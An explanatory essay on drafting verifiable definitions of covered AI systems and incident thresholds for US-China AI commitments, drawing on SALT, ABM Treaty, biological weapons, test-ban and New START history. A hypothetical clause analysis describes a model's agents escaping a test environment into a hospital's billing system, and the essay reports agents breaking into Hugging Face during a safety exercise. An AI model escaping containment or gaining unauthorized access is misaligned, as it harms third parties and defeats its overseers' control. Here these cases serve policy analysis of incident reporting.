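# Defining covered AI systems and alert levels so that international commitments can be verified

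## The commitments at issue and what a verifiable definition is

International commitments on artificial intelligence are promises that governments make to one another about how they will build, test, use or report on AI systems. Governments have decades of practice in making and checking similar promises about weapons and epidemics, but they are just beginning with AI. The first difficulty is wording, because no one can judge whether a government kept a promise until both sides agree on which systems and events it covers and what it requires.

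The most prominent recent case is between the United States and China, whose leaders agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The public texts are only a few sentences each, but they are worth reading closely because whoever drafts a more binding version will probably start from them.

### What the two governments announced

The dialogue dates from May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI, as Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun later confirmed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", particularly one to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Little had preceded the talks apart from a 2024 understanding that humans must control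 the decision to fire nuclear weapons. On the weekend before the September summit, Bessent met Chinese officials again, and the American side proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of certain AI-related national security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments issued no joint statement, but each published its own list of outcomes. HK01's *中美成果清單比較* compared the lists and found a large overlap and no obvious contradiction, though each has items that the other lacks. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) contains its key sentences on AI word for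 word. The Chinese list has eight points, and AI is the seventh. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried the list in full in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) and followed it with a short English version, *Urgent* (2026).

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence", or SI | artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | exchange of views on risks and benefits | the same |
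| Next round | "by November 2026" | in November |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents"; "AI-related incidents" in Xinhua's English |
| Agreement on the name itself | the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | no mention |
| Military crisis communication | no mention | the two militaries will soon sign a memorandum |

Both governments wrote of the "next" round because one had already taken place. 杨 (2026), in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*, a Chinese state radio report, places the first AI dialogue just before Xi's visit, under the existing trade consultations. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first. The discrepancy is harmless, but it shows how quickly two careful readers can reach different counts when nobody has defined what they are counting.

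The small difference in the table between "AI-related incident" and "AI incident" could matter more, because the first phrase is on its face wider. If a criminal gang uses a chatbot to write the emails for an otherwise ordinary fraud, the fraud is related to AI, but few people would call it an AI incident. The difference has had no practical effect so far because neither government attached a duty to either phrase.

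### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The difference in names drew more attention. Trump told reporters he changed the name because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits (Goel, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*). The order left the legal definition for later, giving Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one. Trump has since announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will make the term mandatory, though a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could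 face a free-speech challenge in court (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term*).

Philosophers and computer scientists have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that do not yet exist. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition of it as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would go unused today. The White House now uses the term for everything that people used to call AI, which includes even the spam filter on a government mail server. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used this broader sense at the UN Security Council when he spoke of superintelligence as the technology formerly known as AI.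 Xi had not publicly adopted the new name, and his interpreters kept using the old one.

The two governments had already agreed in May on a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by the term. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". It is useful at a summit because each leader can present the version that suits him at home, but it is of no use to an official who later has to decide whether the other side has broken its commitment.

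### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November, Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a week before he was due to travel to Shenzhen. Trump and Xi planned to meet there alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent raised two subjects that were missing from the September lists, saying that both sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

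Bessent also described the channel in stronger terms, as a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In September the two governments had written only of "communication" about "incidents". "Alerting" implies that each government would report incidents without being asked, and "serious" implies that some incidents would fall below the threshold for an alert. This wording is weak evidence, because the account paraphrases the speech and "serious" may be the reporter's word. Bessent was also speaking before the Shenzhen meeting, so he was listing expectations, and exchanging best practices does not oblige either side to adopt any.

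### What the texts leave open

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, part of the first day's coverage, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the most obvious gap: it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what kind of notification each side would give.

The systems are also undefined, and the two countries would start from different places if they tried to define them. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules on generative AI depend on whether a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. If it does, regulators can look back at how the company trained the model. An agreement that used this test would leave out a model that its developer uses only in-house. The United States, for now, has only an order to find a definition.

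As for the incidents, Bessent has mentioned two dangers that later talks might address: autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, as Yeni Şafak reported. An uncontrolled agent could at least cause an event with a date and a place. Weapons capabilities spread gradually, so it is hard to say when a government should raise the matter with another. A voluntary accord that several American companies signed at the White House on 29 September is a little more specific, though it binds no government. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, according to Goel.

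In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expected the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. The domestic rules matter because private companies hold most advanced AI, so a warning has to go from an engineer to a company lawyer to a ministry before one government can pass it to another.

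The two sides also did not say whether the recipient of a warning must keep the information secret, offer help, or refrain from retaliating while the facts are uncertain. Secrecy may prove the hardest of these. After the summit, Trump said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", CBS News reported. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

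When a voluntary telephone line is silent, the parties learn nothing from the silence. If no call comes from Beijing for six months, Washington cannot tell whether nothing happened, whether something happened that Beijing thought minor, or whether Beijing hid it. The arguments for leaving the terms vague still seem right as far as they go. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear, and other specialists whom VOA consulted would count a first exchange of views as a success. A telephone line also works without definitions, since either side can use it whenever it judges that a call would help, and a quarrel over wording could have delayed the line by years.

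### Promise, definition, verification

This section distinguishes commitments, definitions and verification, which are easily confused. A commitment states what a party will do, and a definition specifies what the commitment covers. Verification is the process by which a party or an independent body judges from evidence whether another party is keeping its commitment.

Drink-driving law shows how a proxy, a threshold and evidence fit together in a verifiable definition. If the law only bans driving while impaired, every driver can promise to obey it, but a driver and a police officer can still disagree in good faith about whether the driver is impaired. Many legislatures have therefore written a number into the law, commonly 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood in Europe. Blood alcohol is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for impairment. The 0.5 figure is a threshold, the stated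 value above which the obligation applies. The breath test supplies the evidence for verification.

A fixed blood-alcohol limit misclassifies some drivers. An exhausted driver who has drunk nothing passes the test, which is a miss, a dangerous case that the definition leaves out. A driver who is perfectly steady at 0.6 fails it, which is a false alarm, a harmless case that the definition includes. Legislators accept both errors because the officer, the driver and the judge can all reach the same answer from one reading.

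An AI agreement needs the same parts. Its covered systems are the AI models or systems to which its obligations apply. The parties worry about what such a system could do in the wrong hands or out of control. They can't measure this directly, so they need a proxy. The usual candidate is the amount of computing power used to train the model.

A definition is verifiable only if officials in both capitals would reach the same answer from the same facts, and if someone who does not control the system can get those facts. "Any model that its developer privately rates as dangerous" fails the second condition, because outsiders cannot see the rating without access to the developer's files. "Any very large data centre" fails the first, since the two sides could look at the same satellite photograph of a building and disagree about whether it is "very large".

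The second condition is much harder to meet between states than on a road. A police officer can stop a car, but an American inspector can enter a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese inspector an American one, only if both governments consent, and each will ask what else the visitor might learn there. A good definition therefore has to rest on facts that a government is willing to let a rival see.

### One clause, word by word

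Suppose a treaty says "Each party shall notify the other of serious incidents involving its advanced AI." Few governments would object to this clause, but it doesn't make clear whether State A must notify State B in the following case. A company with its headquarters in State A is testing an unreleased model. Some of the model's agents, which are programs that act on their own over many steps, get out of the test environment and into the billing system of a hospital in State B, through servers that the company rents in State C. The hospital's billing system is down for 40 minutes, and no patient is harmed. The company finds the traces in its logs nine days later.

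The word "its" is ambiguous because the company is State A's, the servers are in State C, and if the model had been free for anyone to download, the person running it might have been a citizen of State B. The clause also gives no standard of comparison for "advanced". A model that led the field in 2024 is ordinary in 2026, so the parties would have to specify whether a system leaves the category as others overtake it. It is also unclear whether "AI" means the model alone or the model together with the software and tools that let it act.

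"Involving" covers at least three situations: the AI did the damage by itself, a person used it to do damage, or someone stole it. The word "incident" also leaves unclear how to count. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, according to VOA. Most people would call that one incident, but a form that records the number of incidents would need a rule for counting it that way. Drafters would also have to decide whether an escape that staff stop in time counts as an incident.

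In practice, the clause would fail on the word "serious", because State A alone decides what it means when an incident happens. State A may consider forty minutes without billing trivial, while State B may find it alarming because its officials will wonder what else the agents could reach. The clause also sets no deadline for notifying and doesn't say whether the time runs from the break-in, from the ninth day, when the company noticed, or from whenever a ministry heard of it. The duty to notify falls on "each party", meaning the government, so if no law requires the company to report the break-in, State A can comply while knowing nothing about it.

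State B can therefore complain, but it can never show a breach. A tighter draft might require a party to notify a named office of the other party within 72 hours of learning that a model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, and operated by a company registered in its territory, has gained unauthorized access to a computer in the other's territory. Under that version, State A would clearly have to make the call in the hospital case. But the tighter draft omits much that the loose version might have covered, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or a break-in by a model below the computing threshold. State B could confirm the intrusion from the hospital's own logs, but it could not see how much computing power was used to train the model or when State A's ministry learned of the intrusion.

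## How undefined terms stalled earlier arms agreements

In 1975, the Soviet Union was deploying a missile that American officials thought a 1972 agreement should have stopped. They couldn't call it a violation because the two governments had never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile. State B was in much the same position in the hospital example. States also left central terms undefined in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. All four agreements ran into trouble, though it is less clear how much of it the wording caused.

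### "Heavy" missiles, 1972 to 1979

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended on 26 May 1972 with the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A freeze on numbers alone would have let either side put bigger missiles, which can carry more warheads, in its existing launchers. The Americans worried most about the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile, and its successors. Article II of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the agreement did not define either word.

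The Americans had asked for a numerical definition of a heavy ICBM that would also keep the lighter Soviet missile, the SS-11, from growing, and the Soviet delegation refused. On the day of signature, the American delegation stated that the United States would consider an ICBM heavy if it had "a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then in service. It said it was proceeding on the premise that the Soviet side would take this into account. In a 1979 compliance report, reprinted in a Senate hearing record on GovInfo, the State Department acknowledged that the Soviet delegation had called an agreed definition unnecessary throughout the talks and had made clear that it did not accept the American one.

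The Soviet Union then began replacing SS-11s with the much larger SS-19. In early 1975 the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance privately. The State Department conceded in its report that the missile's size was "not a violation", and said the complaint was meant to emphasize how much the distinction mattered to Washington. The two sides soon moved the question to the SALT II negotiations. American officials still listed the heavy-missile definition as unresolved in a paper accompanying a November 1975 draft treaty text, now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

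Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Its text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), defines a heavy ICBM by two weights instead of by volume. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of its payload: the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. An ICBM is heavy if it exceeds, on either measure, the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed on the day of signature. That missile was the SS-19, so the definition ended a seven-year dispute over the SS-19 by setting the limit just above it. The United States gained a barrier against larger missiles but dropped its objection to the SS-19 itself.

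A numerical limit can also be ambiguous, as a related clause shows. In 1972 the two sides agreed that the dimensions of missile silos would not be "significantly increased", and the heads of delegation then confirmed that this meant no more than 10 to 15 percent. They did not say whether a silo could grow by that much in depth, in diameter or in both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to its volume, but making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent because volume increases with the square of the diameter. Doing both adds 52 percent. The SALT II negotiators resolved the ambiguity by capping the increase in internal volume at 32 percent. They also set the baseline as the silo's volume on 26 May 1972 or on the day it became operational, whichever was later.

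More precise drafting did not end all such disputes. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and counted a missile as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type, the SS-25. Moscow said it was a permitted modernization of the older SS-13. Both governments accepted the 5 percent rule but disagreed about how much the SS-13 could carry. By then the treaty had little standing. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States did not ratify it, and in 1986 it dropped its political commitment to the limits, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

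### "Other physical principles", 1985 to 1993

The ABM Treaty let each side keep a small number of missile defence sites and banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. It described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job, so they added Agreed Statement D on systems "based on other physical principles". According to NTI's summary, if anyone created such a system, the parties would discuss specific limits on it in the Standing Consultative Commission. But the negotiators did not specify whether the ban on developing and testing defences in space already applied to lasers.

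This gap mattered little until President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included space-based lasers. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed such systems to be developed and tested and banned only their deployment. Until then, the administration had told Congress and its allies that the treaty prohibited developing and testing them.

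Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane the next day and conceded in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the legal point was ambiguous. Both governments agreed that to "create" a system could include developing and testing it. One group of lawyers argued that the treaty as a whole allowed this only for fixed, land-based systems. Another group replied that neither the treaty's language nor its negotiating record required that conclusion.

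The two governments had also switched positions. In 1972, when neither knew who would be ahead in the technology, the United States wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviet Union resisted them. By the late 1980s the Soviet position, as an American official described it in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, was that the treaty prohibited every system not on its list of permitted ones.

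Nitze also saw that a literal reading could hurt the United States elsewhere. Washington was accusing Moscow of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow answered that the radar tracked objects in space, which another agreed statement allowed without qualification. The American case depended on reading that statement in light of the whole treaty, the method McFarlane had just abandoned for lasers. Nitze added that the planned five-year, $26 billion programme fitted within the traditional interpretation anyway.

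The administration ended up claiming that the broad interpretation was legally correct but keeping its programme within the narrow one, and Congress used its control of the budget to hold it there. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993, after an eight-year dispute that was mostly about permission to run tests the United States was not ready to run.

### Theatre and strategic defences, 1993 to 1997

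The Clinton administration also faced a problem with undefined terms, in the ABM Treaty. The treaty covered defences against "strategic ballistic missiles" and left the parties free to build defences against shorter-range "theatre" missiles, such as the Scuds that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. It also prohibited them from giving a theatre defence the ability to stop a strategic missile, or testing it "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define "strategic ballistic missiles" or "in an ABM mode". The two sides had agreed on secret criteria for "tested in an ABM mode" in 1978, but these left the boundary between the two classes of missile unclear.

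The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains why the boundary between strategic and theatre missile defences had become a problem. In 1972 both sides took "strategic" to mean the missiles that the interim agreement covered, including an old Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s the superpowers had retired such missiles, but China had a theatre missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Under the old standard, a defence designed to stop the CSS-2 would have been a restricted ABM system.

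In 1993, the United States proposed counting an interceptor as an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) weapon only if a test had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. China's CSS-2 missile peaks at around that speed, and modern strategic missiles at 7 kilometres per second or more. Russia wanted to lower the threshold to 3 kilometres per second and cap the interceptor's own speed at the same figure, because a fast interceptor might be able to stop Russian missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. The cap would have allowed the US Army's main new system, whose interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, but blocked two Navy designs that flew at more than 4. The governments disagreed over whether to regulate a system's demonstrated performance or its possible capabilities.

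Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin settled most of this at Helsinki in March 1997, and officials signed the detailed texts that September. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a theatre defence is outside the treaty's limits if, in testing:

- its interceptor never exceeds 3 kilometres per second;
- its target never exceeds 5 kilometres per second;
- the target's range does not exceed 3,500 kilometres.

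The drafters even specified that speed meant speed relative to the Earth. They also agreed to count all space-based interceptors as faster than 3 kilometres per second, whatever their actual speed. This was an early example of the counting rules discussed in the next section.

The negotiators agreed to the same limits on targets for faster interceptors and banned basing them in space, but they left each country to decide for itself whether a system complied. According to the Congressional Research Service, the threshold of 3 kilometres per second therefore separated two sets of rules and was not a speed limit, though some analysts mistook it for one. Five of the six main American programmes fell below the threshold, so the new definition resolved much of the dispute. It did not settle the status of the faster interceptors, which had worried Russia most.

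The agreements never took effect. Republicans in Congress objected to the talks from early 1995, and 22 senators warned that the growing list of technical limits would extend a treaty on strategic defences to theatre defences. Clinton promised to submit the agreements to the Senate after Russia approved another arms treaty, START II. Russia did so in April 2000, but Clinton never submitted them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, which made the boundary irrelevant.

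### Germs without types or quantities

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In Article I, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention lists no agents and sets no quantity limits. It uses purpose as the test because the same anthrax culture could be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Quantity is also a poor guide, since a laboratory can quickly grow a small sample into a large stock.

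The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol with declarations and inspections, and its mandate allowed it to consider definitions, lists of agents and threshold quantities. Russia pressed hard for these, arguing that nobody could judge compliance objectively without them. Western governments feared that any list or threshold would narrow the ban, because a state could hold an unlisted agent, or slightly less than the threshold quantity of a listed one, and claim to be complying.

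The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, tried to avoid this problem with a compromise text in the spring of 2001. He left the general ban in Article I unchanged and put most of the detail into rules on which facilities a state had to declare, such as biodefence programmes and laboratories with the highest level of containment. An official on a routine visit would check whether a declaration was accurate, which is far easier than deciding whether a scientist's purpose is peaceful.

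The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, after more than six years of talks. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the proposed measures would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. His government believed that no change to the text could fix these problems. Negotiators had spent a good deal of time on definitions, but these were not the main American objection.

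Leaving quantities out of the Biological Weapons Convention still creates a problem, because a government that judges its own purposes will usually find them peaceful. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. The US government considered the work defensive, but critics, including some officials, thought that building a delivery device broke the convention whatever the motive.

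### What counts as a nuclear explosion

Parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration told the Senate that it had deliberately left out a definition because a technical description of what was banned seemed unnecessary and would probably have caused problems.

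Weapons scientists sometimes use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium. In a subcritical experiment, the nuclear chain reaction dies out. In a slightly different experiment, it sustains itself for an instant and may release no more energy than a few pounds of TNT. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a "nuclear explosion". Early in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States wanted to exempt releases equivalent to up to about four pounds of TNT, while Russia and France wanted much larger exemptions. No figure suited everyone, and in August 1995 France and the United States came out for a limit of zero. The other three recognized nuclear powers accepted it before the treaty opened for signature. The United States interprets "zero yield" to mean that no self-sustaining chain reaction may occur.

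That understanding rests on official statements and the negotiating record, not on the treaty's text. Opponents of ratification on a congressional commission argued in 2009 that another country could therefore interpret the ban more loosely and test at low yields. Supporters answer that all five powers publicly accepted zero, so a country that tests at low yields is cheating and can't claim to have misunderstood. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether low-yield tests took place, and only partly about what the words mean.

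The recent accusations are of this factual kind. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020, which China also denied. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organization, said that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time. But the network is designed to detect explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so the lack of a detection does not rule out a smaller one.

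Even the word "testing" has caused confusion. When President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

A clearer definition would do little to settle the accusations, which have been argued over for thirty years. "No self-sustaining chain reaction" is an exact limit, but an outsider cannot see whether a laboratory has exceeded it by a few pounds of explosive yield inside a steel vessel. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China are among those that have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

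### Whether the wording was to blame

The vague terms arguably did more good than harm. Negotiators often leave a term undefined because they cannot agree on what it should mean. In 1972 an American definition of "heavy" would have ruled out a missile that Moscow was already developing, so insisting on it would probably have meant either no limit on heavy missiles or no agreement at all. President Nixon also wanted a deal before that year's election. Diplomats call this use of vague terms "constructive ambiguity", and it resembles what Liu found useful in the Chinese and American accounts of "strategic stability".

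The parties benefited from the agreement even while the difficult term remained undefined. The freeze on launchers took effect, and the Standing Consultative Commission let them argue in private. In 1973, American intelligence saw new silos at Soviet launch sites, which would have been illegal if they were missile launchers. Moscow replied that they were hardened control bunkers, and Washington accepted this after years of discussion and further intelligence. The parties also resolved a dispute over whether the Kamchatka Peninsula was a permitted test range by agreeing on a clarification.

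Vagueness can also keep a ban from becoming outdated. The general wording of the Biological Weapons Convention covers synthetic germs that nobody could have listed in 1972. If the treaty had relied on a precise list, anyone who wanted to evade the ban could have chosen germs that were not listed.

Politics seems a better explanation than wording for most of the outright failures. SALT II had the missing definition and still went unratified after the invasion of Afghanistan. The 1997 agreements on theatre missile defences had definitions precise to the kilometre per second, but they failed because many in Washington no longer wanted the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which clearly violated the existing text. The Krasnoyarsk dispute ended without any change to the text of the ABM Treaty. Relations between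 the two governments had improved, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

An undefined term favours whoever acts first. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-19 missile while the United States negotiated, and by 1979 any definition had to accommodate it. Such episodes also weaken domestic support for the next agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the ambiguities in SALT were deliberate and served Soviet strategic interests. That claim was probably right about the SS-19, and it gave opponents a reason to distrust whatever the two governments signed next.

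The SS-19 is the best evidence that wording matters, since the quarrel over its classification ended once the parties had a definition. The talks on theatre defences partly support this view, because the old term no longer fit the missiles of the 1990s. The laser dispute would not have arisen without both a gap in the text and an administration that wanted to use it. The biological weapons talks mostly support the political explanation. The test ban fits neither explanation well, because its main problem now is that outsiders cannot measure very small explosions.

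The failures call for different remedies, depending on what the parties lacked:

| What was missing | Example | What negotiators tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit to count | Germs "of types and in quantities" without a peaceful purpose | Declarations of facilities | The United States rejected the draft |
| A threshold | "Heavy" missiles | Launch-weight and throw-weight limits in SALT II | Agreement after seven years, with the SS-19 still classed as light |
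| An agreed measurement | Very small nuclear explosions; the SS-13's payload | Seismic monitoring; talks over the data | Disputes that a clearer definition could not settle |
| A rule for new technology | Lasers; fast theatre interceptors | A promise to consult; speed and range limits | Eight years of argument over lasers; limits that never took effect |

A clause requiring notification of "serious incidents" involving "advanced AI" would lack a threshold, a unit, a quantity that outsiders can measure, and a default rule for new technology. Negotiators can agree on a threshold if they are willing to bargain, although the SS-19 suggests that they should do so before either side has built the system in question. A missing unit takes more thought, because they may have to regulate something related to what worries them instead, as Tóth did with facilities. If outsiders cannot measure a quantity,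 the parties have to arrange access or choose a different one. For new technology, they need a default rule that applies until they agree on another. Agreed Statement D provided for a discussion but did not clearly state what each side could do before it took place. A unilateral statement does not fill any of these gaps, as the American delegation found when it read out its own definition in 1972.

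## Turning a concern into something an inspector can count

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limits "strategic offensive arms" without defining the term. This caused little trouble because the treaty lists the missiles, launchers and bombers that count toward its limits, and its protocol defines them closely enough to cover modernized replacements. To address their fear of a nuclear attack, the two governments counted hardware, most of it large enough for a satellite to photograph.

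Other agreements have used missile range, the weight of nuclear material and lists of named chemicals in the same way. All of these proxies misclassify some cases, as a blood-alcohol limit does.

### Launchers with and without missiles

New START's predecessor, the START I treaty of 1991, relied heavily on counting rules, agreed conventions that assign a number or category to an object regardless of what it actually contains. Under the *START Treaty Definitions Annex*, a long-range missile counted as deployed if a deployed launcher contained it or was "considered to contain" it. In practice, almost every silo and submarine tube counted as loaded until its owner eliminated it. The treaty also assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The American Trident D-5 counted as carrying eight, although by 2010 most carried fewer, according to the Arms Control Association. An inspector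 could calculate an upper limit on warheads by counting silos and tubes and multiplying by the assigned numbers, without opening anything.

This method counted some launchers and missiles as deployed when they were not. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives several examples. After the United States retired its Peacekeeper missile, the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did 96 tubes on four submarines, although the Navy had converted the submarines to another role and the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. Some missiles in storage bunkers counted as deployed while others beside them did not, because the number counted as deployed had to match the number of submarine tubes.

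New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it actually contained a missile. Launchers for tests, training and space launches always counted as non-deployed. When a crew took a missile out for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other side. Every missile carried a unique identifier, so the two governments could track it in a shared database.

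New START allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 1,550 warheads counted on them. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The negotiators added this limit because a country could otherwise have kept hundreds of spare silos empty and filled them quickly after leaving the treaty.

New Paradigms Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* pointed out that New START's definitions were partly circular: a deployed missile was one in a deployed launcher, and a non-deployed launcher was one without a deployed missile. This hardly mattered, since anyone who looked into a silo could see whether it held a missile. The paper's complaint about spare missiles was more serious, because the treaty set no limit on missiles in storage. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), the parties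 relied instead on monitoring stored missiles, keeping them away from deployment sites, and banning rapid-reload systems.

The drafters also had to decide when a new weapon began to count. A silo counted once builders had installed and closed its door, and a bomber when it first came out of the assembly building. A missile counted when it first left the factory, and for solid-fuelled missiles the owner had to give 48 hours' notice so that the other side's satellites could watch. The drafters chose these moments because the other side could observe them, even though the weapon might still be far from ready for use.

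### One bomber, one warhead

New START replaced START I's fixed warhead numbers for missiles with a count of reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. A cone carrying a conventional explosive also counted. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that "warhead" in the treaty meant a unit of account. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its cones. The host country could cover the cones to hide their design, but inspectors had to be able to tell how many there were.

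This method would have given a count of zero for bombers, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard them. The weapons are stored in bunkers, some at the bomber bases. Kristensen (2010), an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, reports that American officials said they had wanted to count the real number but Russia would not accept inspections of the bunkers. The two sides instead agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead.

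The effect is easiest to see in the American figures for 1 September 2022, which appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The United States had 1,377 warheads on deployed missiles. It also had 33 deployed B-52 bombers and 10 deployed B-2s, which added 43 warheads for a treaty total of 1,420. Other ways of counting give very different results:

| What to count | Bomber weapons | Total with missile warheads | What the other side would have to see |
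|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons aboard on an ordinary day | 0 | 1,377 | The inside of the bombers |
| One per deployed bomber | 43 | 1,420 | The bombers |
| Weapons stored at bomber bases | about 300 | about 1,680 | Bunkers at those bases |
| All weapons assigned to bombers | about 790 | about 2,170 | Bunkers anywhere in the country |
| The most that the 43 bombers could carry | 820 | 2,197 | The bombers, plus an agreed load for each type |

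The figure of 300 is an estimate for 2024 from *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024). SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimated 788 assigned weapons in January 2023 and gave maximum loads of 20 for a B-52 and 16 for a B-2. The last row is therefore 33 B-52s times 20 weapons, plus 10 B-2s times 16.

The treaty figure of 43 is about a seventh of the 300 weapons stored at the bases, but it was much easier to check. Bombers are large enough for satellites to find, inspectors could visit them, and their number changes slowly. To confirm the figure of 300, Russian inspectors would have had to enter the bunkers and tell weapons from empty containers. They would also have had to return often, because a convoy could deliver more weapons overnight.

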